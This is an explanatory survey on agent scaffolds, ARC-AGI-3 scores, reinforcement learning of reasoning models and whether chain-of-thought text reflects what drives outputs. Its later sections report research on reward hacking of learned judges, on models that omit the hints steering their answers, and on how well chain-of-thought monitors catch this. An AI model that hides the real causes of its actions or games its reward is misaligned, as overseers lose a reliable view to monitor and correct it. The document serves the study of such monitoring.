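ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. An agent has to work out the rules and the aim by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for one model in two scaffolds.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
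|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

The scaffolds differ in what they preserve between moves. The Standard harness preserves only the notes the model writes down. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, and it compacts long conversations to make room.

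Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why this matters. The official scaffold deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again at each move. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI did not give a separate score for each change.

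OpenAI has an interest in explaining away its models' low scores, but ARC Prize ran its own tests of Astra and found an even larger effect. With the reasoning setting at "none", there should have been little or no reasoning to preserve, yet the Provider Adapter still added 61 points. This suggests that much of the benefit came from how the adapter handled the conversation history.

The Provider Adapter contains no solutions to the games, so Astra must have been able to solve nearly all of them, as the overhang view would predict. However, OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning. The Standard harness removes this access, which Astra learned to use, so part of the 37-point gap between its best scores comes from having to work in an unfamiliar way. ARC Prize now reports both results. It uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and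 it thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions too.

The model also made a large difference. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Many reports compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but both the model and the harness differed between those scores. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its earlier coverage made the same comparison.

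### Four ways to run one model

Each puzzle in the older ARC-AGI-1 has a few pairs of coloured grids that share a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Moghe and Chin (2026), in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, tested DeepSeek V3.2 on 400 public puzzles with its reasoning mode turned off, using the same model in four ways.

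| Method | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 15.5% | not listed |
| One answer with a structured chain of thought | 30.0% | not listed |
| Explorers and a programmer | 57.5% | $0.25 |
| The same, with new exploration after failures | 67.25% | $0.62 |

In the third method, the model studies the example grids in five separate calls and describes possible rules. In another call, it reads all the descriptions and writes a Python program that carries out the rule. The scaffold runs the program on the examples, where the right answers are known, and gives any errors back to the model. The method produces five such programs and submits answers from the two that do best on the examples. In the fourth method, when the model's current idea for the program is failing, it can request two more calls to study the examples.

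Moghe and Chin also removed parts of the third method. Removing the scratchpad for the programmer's thoughts lowered the score by 5.75 points, while removing the chance to repair a program after seeing its errors lowered it by only 0.75 points. The examples were useful mainly for choosing among finished programs, and this selection already achieved about 95% of the best result possible with those candidates. Most of the remaining puzzles had no correct program among the candidates, so Moghe and Chin added more exploration, which raised the score by almost ten points.

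A gain of 52 points with the same weights is strong evidence that the model had ability that a single answer didn't use. But the better methods also called the model many more times, so the gain reflects extra computation as well as the design of the loop. Turning off the model's reasoning mode also gave the scaffold more room to improve results than it would have had with a model that reasons at length by default.

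### What a loop can supply

If each attempt at a problem has a chance p of being right, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 64%. A scaffold that can recognise the right answer can thus succeed often with a model that rarely succeeds on a single attempt. If the model's chance on each attempt is zero, more attempts don't help. Without a reliable check, the scaffold may submit a wrong answer even when one of the attempts was right.

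A scaffold can also preserve what the model has worked out, as the Provider Adapter did. It can supply tools too, though stronger models can build more of these themselves. In another ARC-AGI-3 scaffold, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own programs to find routes through a maze and predict how the guards would move. The scaffold's developers only had to provide a safe place to run them.

Checking seems to help in ordinary tasks too. In HAL's logs from three benchmarks, agents that tried to verify their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. This is only a correlation, and results may be easier to check on easier tasks. Shi and colleagues also noticed that Terminus-2 was weaker on tasks that need several rounds of repair because it moves the model through planning, execution and completion in order, while Codex and Claude Code let the model keep revising its work.

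A scaffold is much less able to correct a model's understanding of the problem. Shi and colleagues examined 6,028 attempts by leading models at hard tasks, using an AI judge for most of them. In every scaffold, the most common failures were wrong facts, faulty algorithms and changes that broke hidden tests. A search tool might supply a missing fact, but the model still has to evaluate the results. Gemini sometimes abandoned a correct initial answer after reading conflicting information online.

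The overhang view is right when the model can already do the work but the scaffold doesn't provide something it needs, as with o3 on SWE-bench Verified Mini and Astra on ARC-AGI-3. It is also right when the model succeeds occasionally and its answers can be checked exactly. Once an agent has suitable memory and tools, the ceiling view is usually the better guide, because the rest of the agent's performance depends mostly on the model's judgement.

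The contributions of the loop and the model are becoming harder to measure separately. HAL's team first expected one scaffold to work for many models, but reconsidered after the Claude Code result. A company that develops both the model and the scaffold can train the model to work well in that scaffold. A test in a neutral scaffold may therefore underestimate the model, while a test in the company's own scaffold cannot separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's.

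## What changes when the monologue is trained instead of prompted?

Developers use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results both to fit a model to a scaffold and to make reasoning models. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, as one of the first large-scale uses of this method for reasoning. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was the first model with publicly available weights to match o1.

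### How the training works

DeepSeek describes its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It first trained a version called R1-Zero, starting directly from a base model. It gave this model no worked examples, because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. The training repeats five steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its own chain of thought. Random sampling makes them differ.
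2. A program scores the answers. For mathematics it compares the final result with the known one, and for code it runs tests. There is also a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
3. The training program compares each score with the other scores for that question.
4. It adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.
5. The updated model answers new questions.

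The comparison in step 3 gives each answer an advantage,

A_i = (r_i − mean r) / std r

where r_i is the reward for answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over all answers to that question. Suppose the model answers 47 × 36 four times, always in the right format, so that only correctness matters. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433.

| Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
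|---|---|---|
| 1692 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 1682 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1592 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 1800 | 0 | −0.58 |

A rare success gets a large advantage. If three of the four answers had been right, each right answer would have received only +0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. If all four had been right or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the question.

For each answer, training tries to increase

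min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i) − βD

Here ρ_i is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so making a good answer more likely stops increasing the objective once the ratio passes 1 + ε. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for moving. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

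The advantage applies to the whole answer, including the chain of thought. Nobody grades the individual steps, so training also reinforces a faulty step if the final result happens to be right.

### What R1-Zero learned

Each update used 512 answers, so the full run of 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers.

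The chains of thought also grew steadily, to thousands of tokens in some cases, although the reward did not depend on length. The model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches. At one point in training, it suddenly began to use "wait" much more often when it reflected on its work. In one example, it squared an equation twice to remove the roots, then stopped and started again from the original equation.

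These habits may predate the training. Yue and colleagues cite several studies that found the same kind of reflection in models before reinforcement learning. The training could then have made an occasional habit regular.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added further stages to make R1. It first trained the model on thousands of examples of more conversational reasoning, then used reinforcement learning. The next stage was fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). A final round of reinforcement learning covered general requests as well.

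No simple program can score answers to general requests, so DeepSeek trained other models to judge helpfulness and safety. It used these preference scores only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps. With more of these steps, the model could learn to get high scores without giving better answers, a problem known as reward hacking. This is a major reason the method works best in mathematics and programming, where exact checks are available.

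### Training a model to correct itself

Prompting a model to reread its answers often makes them worse. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced SCoRe, which trains the model on its own first and second attempts.

On the MATH benchmark, the second attempt was 4.4 points more accurate than the first. The share of wrong answers that the model fixed rose from 9.5% to 14.5%, while the rate at which it turned correct answers into wrong ones fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. Much of the benefit came from leaving correct answers alone. After training on one set of programming problems, the model also gained 12.2 points between attempts on a different set, HumanEval.

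The study also tried ordinary fine-tuning on pairs of first and second attempts. This worked nearly as well as SCoRe when the model repaired a fixed collection of faulty programs, but it made the model worse at correcting its own mistakes. A trained model makes different mistakes from those in a fixed collection, so it seems to need practice correcting its own.

SCoRe weakens the claim that models cannot correct their reasoning without external feedback. The model revised its answers in the test without any such feedback, although it had received a great deal during training, when a checker scored its attempts.

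### Training the whole agent loop

The same method can train an agent. In place of a single answer, the model produces a run of thoughts and actions, with an observation from the environment after each action. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) describes this for an agent in the ReAct format. If y is a complete run on question q and R(y) is its reward, training tries to maximise the average reward,

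J(θ) = E[R(y)]

over the training questions and the runs that a model with weights θ produces.

Suppose an agent has to find the nationality of a film's director. In one run it searches for the film, reads the director's name, searches for the director and answers correctly. In another it searches only for the film and guesses wrong. The checker scores only the final answers, but the successful run gets the higher advantage, so training makes its plan, second search and use of the results more likely. The observations come from the environment, so the model doesn't have to learn to predict them.

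Since 2024, researchers have trained agents this way to browse the web, write code and use other tools. Long runs make training harder because one reward covers many actions, and it may be unclear which of them mattered. The record of a run can also outgrow the context window. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that compresses the history of tool use during training, so the model learns to work from summaries.

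For one test in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) put models from before and after such training into the same situations and compared their next actions. They used FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into a hole, and a programming task in which the agent can revise its code over several turns. To test recovery from mistakes, they inserted a wrong action just before the model's turn.

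| | FrozenLake | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model chose the better action, all situations | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| Trained model chose the better action, after an inserted error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success after an inserted error, before training | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success after an inserted error, after training | 51.3% | 38.5% |

Training made the agent considerably better at recovering from errors, but it did not improve the typical action and may have made it slightly worse. In the programming task, the reward for complete runs rose during training while the quality of single steps gradually fell. A likely reason is that an early mistake is not penalized in training if the agent repairs it before the run ends.

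Recovery takes time, so the trained agents' advantage shrank when they had few turns, and on some tasks they did worse than the untrained model. Zhu and colleagues reduced this problem by varying the number of turns during training. Relying on recovery is also risky when an agent can't undo an action, such as making a payment or deleting a database. Rewarding good individual steps helped in FrozenLake, where a program can calculate the value of each move, but not on a tool-use benchmark that lacked such an exact measure.

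### What many attempts reveal

If a model's accuracy rises from 10% to 40%, it may have learned to solve new problems, or it may solve the same ones more often. Researchers try to separate these with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. They usually make n attempts, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With two correct answers in ten attempts, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is about 78%. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems.

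The comparison is between a trained model and the model that reinforcement learning started from. Papers on the subject often call the starting model the base model, even if it has already been instruction-tuned.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k for large k. Suppose a starting model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts. After training, it solves one in 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 45%, but pass@64 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

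Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models generally overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. The table tracks a 7-billion-parameter model through one training run, using test problems similar to those it trained on.

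| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 23 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 at least once. After training, it solved 19, all among those 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training made the models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without adding new kinds of reasoning. They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from the written reasoning of a stronger one, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

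With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the starting model had at least one correct chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems. The programming results are also hard to explain by luck, because a program has to pass every test.

But the losses at 256 attempts were often small. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, some of the trained models slightly outscored the starting model even at pass@256. The evidence that training adds no new abilities is therefore stronger than the evidence that it always removes old ones.

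### Replies and further tests

In a 2025 project called ProRL, Liu and colleagues trained models for much longer. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), they argue that prolonged training keeps the trained model ahead even with many attempts. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) gives a more mixed account, in which the range of solvable problems kept growing on some difficult programming tasks and some unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others.

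*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found some support for both sides. Before training, a small model could solve, within 64 attempts, all 29 of the GSM8K problems that the researchers picked because it got them wrong before training and right afterwards. In a longer run, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% after training had seemed to reach its limit, not counting improvements in format. The researchers call this a modest gain in reasoning, though higher accuracy alone doesn't show that the model could solve new problems.

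A fall in overall pass@256 can also hide gains on individual problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and found that some the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others stopped being solvable. When the researchers limited updates to problems with no successes in eight tries, pass@256 rose above the starting model's. Training on problems the model often solved tended to lower it. Part of the loss that Yue and colleagues found may therefore come from training too long on easy problems.

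*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compares 20 publicly released models, including a later version of ProRL, with their starting models and divides the change in pass@1 into three parts. Finishing means answering before the token limit, and reliability means being right more often after finishing. Reach is the gain on problems that the starting model finished eight times and always got wrong, minus the loss on problems that the trained model finished eight times and always got wrong.

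Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only about five held up after more attempts or a reading of the solutions. When token limits were tight, most of the change came from finishing answers within the limit. For the later ProRL model, finishing accounted for the whole gain on physics at the token limit used in its training.

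Extra tokens often let the starting models catch up. On one group of problems where the trained models did better with a 4,000-token limit, they scored 68% and the starting models 44%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%.

Yang's study is a single-author preprint, and its starting models had already learned from stronger reasoning models, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to add. But the test treated eight failures as a sign that a model couldn't solve a problem. That is weak evidence, so new abilities should have been fairly easy to find. Finding so few is therefore good evidence that these models mostly became quicker and more reliable.

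### Do agents differ?

Yue and colleagues had suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might let reinforcement learning expand what a model can do. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, using a 7-billion-parameter model that could search a small collection of Wikipedia paragraphs. They counted how many of 100 questions each version of the model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

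| Type of problem | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning on expert runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics without tools | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

In the last row, reinforcement learning added five problems and lost one, while fine-tuning on expert runs added three and lost seven. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches agents new capabilities when a task requires linked steps.

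That conclusion rests on small numbers. If training had no real effect, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Adding the other search questions gives ten gains and two losses, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Zhu and colleagues provide broader support, because their trained model stayed ahead on their four agent benchmarks as they increased the number of attempts.

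Yet the trained agent may be using strategies the starting model already had. Zhai and colleagues found that training mainly reinforced the existing strategies that led to correct answers. They also found that it improved the agent's use of the information it found more than its choice of what to search for.

These findings fit together because probabilities multiply over a long run. Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices, and the starting model makes each one correctly half the time. It then completes the task about once in a million attempts, so all 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If training raises the chance of each correct choice to 90%, about 12% of runs succeed. Pass@256 would then show a new ability, although the starting model could already make each choice correctly.

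Zhu and colleagues found some evidence of this in tests on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks in a computer terminal. The starting model assigned only slightly lower probability to the trained agent's individual actions than to its own. But the trained model assigned its successful runs a far higher probability than the starting model did. Only the second measure included the written reasoning, so part of the difference may come from a change in how the model writes it.

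### Why some models improve and others stall

Reinforcement learning needs at least an occasional success, because a group of attempts that all fail has no advantages to learn from. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that a model learns a new action only after that action has succeeded in enough groups. The researchers could calculate the required number before training, and it held for several model sizes and training methods.

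*Primitives and Paths* (2026) found a similar result on artificial tasks. Reinforcement learning improved only models that already produced some complete solutions. Knowing the component skills was not always enough, because a model might never combine them correctly by chance. Examples of how to combine the skills led to some first successes, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

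Certain habits make such successes more likely. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied four of them: checking a result, backtracking from a failed approach, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the goal. Models that already showed these habits improved more through reinforcement learning. Some models that lacked them also improved significantly after a little fine-tuning on them.

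Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the habits help cause the improvement. The fine-tuning experiment supports this better than a comparison of different models would, because those models could differ in many other ways. But the useful habits probably depend on the task, and creative writing may need different ones from arithmetic.

*Select and Improve* (2026) ran a more controlled experiment, teaching some models to reason only forwards, some only backwards, and some both ways before reinforcement learning. On harder problems, the forward models levelled off at about 60% accuracy and the backward models at about 50%, and reinforcement learning did not give either group the strategy it lacked. The models with both strategies did better because they could learn which one suited each type of problem.

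### Learning how to reason, or when

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to get a base model to reason like its trained version without changing its weights. They used the trained model's internal activity to sort the sentences in its chains of thought into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they found a vector that made the base model more likely to produce such a step when added to its internal vectors.

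They then built a hybrid in which the base model wrote the text while the trained model ran alongside it. When the two disagreed about the next token, the trained model's internal activity determined which vector to add.

| Model, with 32 billion parameters | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 69.5% | 61.1% |
| Hybrid | 95.5% | 81.8% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 97.2% | 95.8% |

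The hybrids closed about 76% of the gap between the base models and the versions trained by reinforcement learning, averaged over four model sizes and three mathematics benchmarks. They needed a vector at only about 5% to 12% of tokens. For models trained by distillation, the hybrids closed only 11% of the gap. Choosing the kind of step at random closed only 20% to 28% of the gap in the two models tested.

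Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches new ones. The results support the first claim fairly well for these models. But the trained model helped decide where to intervene and how strongly, so the hybrid could have used some of the trained model's information about the problem as well as its timing. The weaker results for distilled models might also mean that the method failed to find suitable vectors.

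The strongest support for the conclusion comes from models that were trained like R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model. QwQ-32B, which was trained with both fine-tuning on worked reasoning and reinforcement learning, behaved more like a distilled model, with about 20% of its gap closed. R1 also combined the two methods, so learning "when" may explain only part of its improvement.

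### How far the dispute is settled

For mathematics problems with a single answer, the evidence strongly suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, but it does not rule out that training can add new ones. Longer training and harder problems seem to help in some cases, though the gains found so far are usually modest. *What Broke & Why* (2026) states that reinforcement learning "does not expand" what a model can do, based partly on a fall in pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. That is one problem in 30, which is too small a difference to support such a general claim.

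Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new skill. A language model gives almost every text some tiny probability, so with enough attempts it could in principle produce any solution. "Cannot solve" therefore has to mean "did not solve within k attempts", and whether a skill counts as new depends on k. An agent that has to act correctly for hours can't rely on a solution that appears once in a million runs, so greater reliability can matter as much in practice as a new skill.

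It is less certain whether agent training adds more than reliability. The direct tests suggest that it expands what models can do to some extent on tasks with linked steps, but these tests are recent and include few long tasks. Most of the evidence in the wider dispute also comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. Outside researchers generally can't compare the leading commercial agents with the models they were trained from.

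## Does the written monologue show what drives the action?

Reinforcement learning rewards a chain of thought that ends in the right answer, even if its steps do not describe how the model reached it. People still tend to read the steps as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 papers from the previous year that used chain of thought also treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

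A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects what determined the output. Studies of faithfulness test three different claims: that the text affected the output, that the reasons it gives are real, and that it leaves none out. A text can meet one and fail another. Suppose an agent writes that a hotel is cheap and central, then books it. The text affected the choice if the agent would have booked elsewhere without writing that sentence. The reasons are real if price and location influenced the choice. The text leaves a reason out if the agent also favoured the hotel because it came first in the search results.

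| Claim | How researchers test it | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The text affects the output | Shorten or alter the text and ask for the answer again | The answer stays the same |
| The text gives real reasons | Change something that shifts the answer, then read the explanation | The explanation credits something that made no difference |
| The text gives all the reasons | Add a hint that changes the answer and look for it in the text | The text never mentions the hint |

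### Cutting and corrupting the text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to a 175-billion-parameter model trained as an assistant. In one test, they cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and asked for an answer at that point. In another, they replaced one sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there.

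One question asks what percentage of a population owns at least four televisions, if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The model originally worked out 7.2%, correctly. When a sentence in its written reasoning was altered to say 20% instead of 24%, the model used the false number and got 6%, even though the question still said 24%. Since 6% was not among the options, it chose 4.67%.

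The table shows how much the answers depended on the text for four of the eight sets. A score of 0 means the shortened or altered text always led to the original answer, and 1 means it never did.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Effect of cutting | Effect of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
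| MMLU (broad exam) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

On ARC Easy, the model nearly always gave the same answer with or without a chain of thought. On LogiQA, its answers depended on the chain of thought even though it hardly improved them, so a chain of thought can drive an answer without making it better.

Larger models often depended less on the written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems, models depended on the text less as they got larger and as the sums got easier. Lanham and colleagues suspect that a more capable model can often answer confidently without the text.

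They also had a model paraphrase the reasoning, to check whether the exact wording carried hidden information. Accuracy stayed about the same. But they couldn't independently observe what happened inside the model, so they could rule out some kinds of unfaithfulness but could not show that the reasoning was faithful.

### Hints that the text leaves out

Turpin and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that a model's answer can be decided by something its explanation doesn't mention. They put biasing features into prompts, such as worked examples whose correct answers followed a pattern. According to Lanham and colleagues, the model's answer followed the bias while its explanation gave other reasons. As a forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains, the test compares similar prompts that differ in the biasing feature. If the answers differ but no explanation mentions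 the feature, the explanations cannot account for the difference.

Chen and colleagues applied this kind of test to reasoning models in 2025, adding six types of hint to multiple-choice questions. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that left the hint out was longer than reasoning that mentioned it. A model trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

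Young then gave the same six types of hint to 12 models with publicly available weights. The share of cases in which a model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on model family and training method than on size. The low rates found in 2025 therefore don't apply to reasoning models in general. Small differences between studies mean little, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

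A keyword count found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. The data don't establish this, because a final answer normally leaves out most of the reasoning, and a keyword can also match a passing remark. Still, users who see only the answer may learn much less about a hint than those who see the reasoning.

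Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint may show only that an explanation is incomplete. A model's output depends on a very large number of internal values, and a short text must omit most of them. They tested three small models whose chains omitted the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it had changed the answer. Replacing those chains with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings and 60% in one, so the text had affected the answer even though it left out the hint.

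They also sampled many chains for each question. When the hint came from a supposed Stanford professor, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it was close to 90% for Gemma 3 4B, but below 50% for the other two models. So Gemma could often put the professor's influence into words, but a user normally reads only one chain and may not see it mentioned. For hints in metadata or visual marks, more samples hardly helped.

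### Tasks that need the text

A model can use a hint such as "a professor thinks the answer is A" without working anything out, so it has little need to write about it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) examines whether the monologue contains enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, even if it is incomplete.

METR collected mathematics problems that a model got wrong in all ten attempts, and gave it a clue to each answer. If the model then answered correctly, it had almost certainly used the clue. The 131 clues varied in difficulty. One, hidden in a message about a code change, gave the answer 4,056 as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a Latin phrase. For each clue, METR measured how likely the model was to find the answer without writing any reasoning. The three clues it copied from an earlier Anthropic test were so easy that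 the models needed no written reasoning for them.

The results were very different when the clues were too hard for a model to use without a chain of thought. In 21,272 such runs, METR found only three in which the text plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. This standard is looser than the one in the hint studies, because a model could meet it by writing out the calculation while giving a false source for the numbers. By the stricter standard, which requires a model to say that it used the clue, the models were unreliable even on hard clues.

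METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning without seeing the clue and judge whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. These false alarms would be a serious burden if misuse were rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, o3 would flag about 38 runs that did not, along with the one that did. The experiment also needed an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and METR worried that this could have made them mention the clues more often. Still, there were many runs, and the main finding agrees with Lanham and colleagues' results, where answers depended most on the written reasoning in the question sets that were hardest for the model.

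### What the model settles before it writes

*Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes, small classifiers trained to read a particular piece of information from a model's internal vectors, to predict the model's final answer as it wrote its reasoning. It compared the probes with a monitor that saw only the text. On MMLU, the probes could predict the answer from the start of the reasoning, well before the text indicated it. On harder questions, the probes and the monitor improved together as the text went on, which suggests that the model was working out the answer as it wrote.

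A single chain of reasoning can contain both steps that affect the answer and steps that don't. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of the final answer after each step. The probability often jumped at one step, where passing guesses gave way to a stable answer. The steps after that read like reasoning but left the answer unchanged, and stopping at the jump shortened the chains by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy.

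Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how models decide whether to call a tool, a decision that agents make constantly. A probe could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Shifting the model's internal vectors towards the opposite decision changed what it did in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often went on to justify the new decision in its text.

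In those cases, the text did not give the real reason, because the researchers had caused the change themselves. It is harder to say how often this happens in ordinary use. Many decisions to call a tool are easy (a question about today's weather needs one), and the studies of harder questions suggest that early decisions are less common there. An early prediction also shows only which choice the model is likely to make, and later text might still change the outcome.

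For easy hints, the internal vectors can be at least as informative as the text. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin that used probes to predict whether a model would use a hint. Probes applied before any reasoning did as well as a language model that read the whole chain of reasoning, and probes applied after the reasoning did better still.

### The case against reading the text as thought

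Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue that the text can help a model without meaning anything to a reader. They suggest treating it as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, some added text PA may raise the model's chance of success:

P(LLM(T + PA) solves T) > P(LLM(T) solves T)

Training that rewards only right answers favours text that meets this condition, which doesn't require the text to be true or even readable.

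Their strongest evidence comes from transformers that members of the group trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a standard search algorithm's steps for solving it, and the resulting path. Because the algorithm was known, a program could check the steps that the trained models wrote. The models often wrote invalid steps before a correct path. The researchers then changed the training data so that each maze came with the steps from a different maze. Models trained only on these swapped steps solved new mazes about as well as models trained on correct steps, or better. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct and swapped steps, which suggests that the models needed the steps to follow a consistent pattern more than they needed them to be correct.

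The group found something similar when it fine-tuned existing models to answer questions. Training on right answers worked better when the steps were wrong than when they were right. In another experiment, people who saw the reasoning or a summary of it were more likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw the answer alone.

These results show that useful text can be meaningless, but the researchers had deliberately trained the models on meaningless text. In the television question, by contrast, a false percentage changed the later calculation as a reader would expect, and METR's models wrote out how they solved the hard clues. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that such text can sometimes have a meaning that people can interpret, but argue that readers can't rely on this and that trust should come from checking the solution. The evidence supports that advice better than it supports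 treating all reasoning text as meaningless.

They also exclude tool calls from their argument. The receiving program must be able to interpret a tool call, and the call's effects may be irreversible. If the model writes a command to delete a file, the scaffold will delete it regardless of what led the model to write the command.

### Do agents do what they write?

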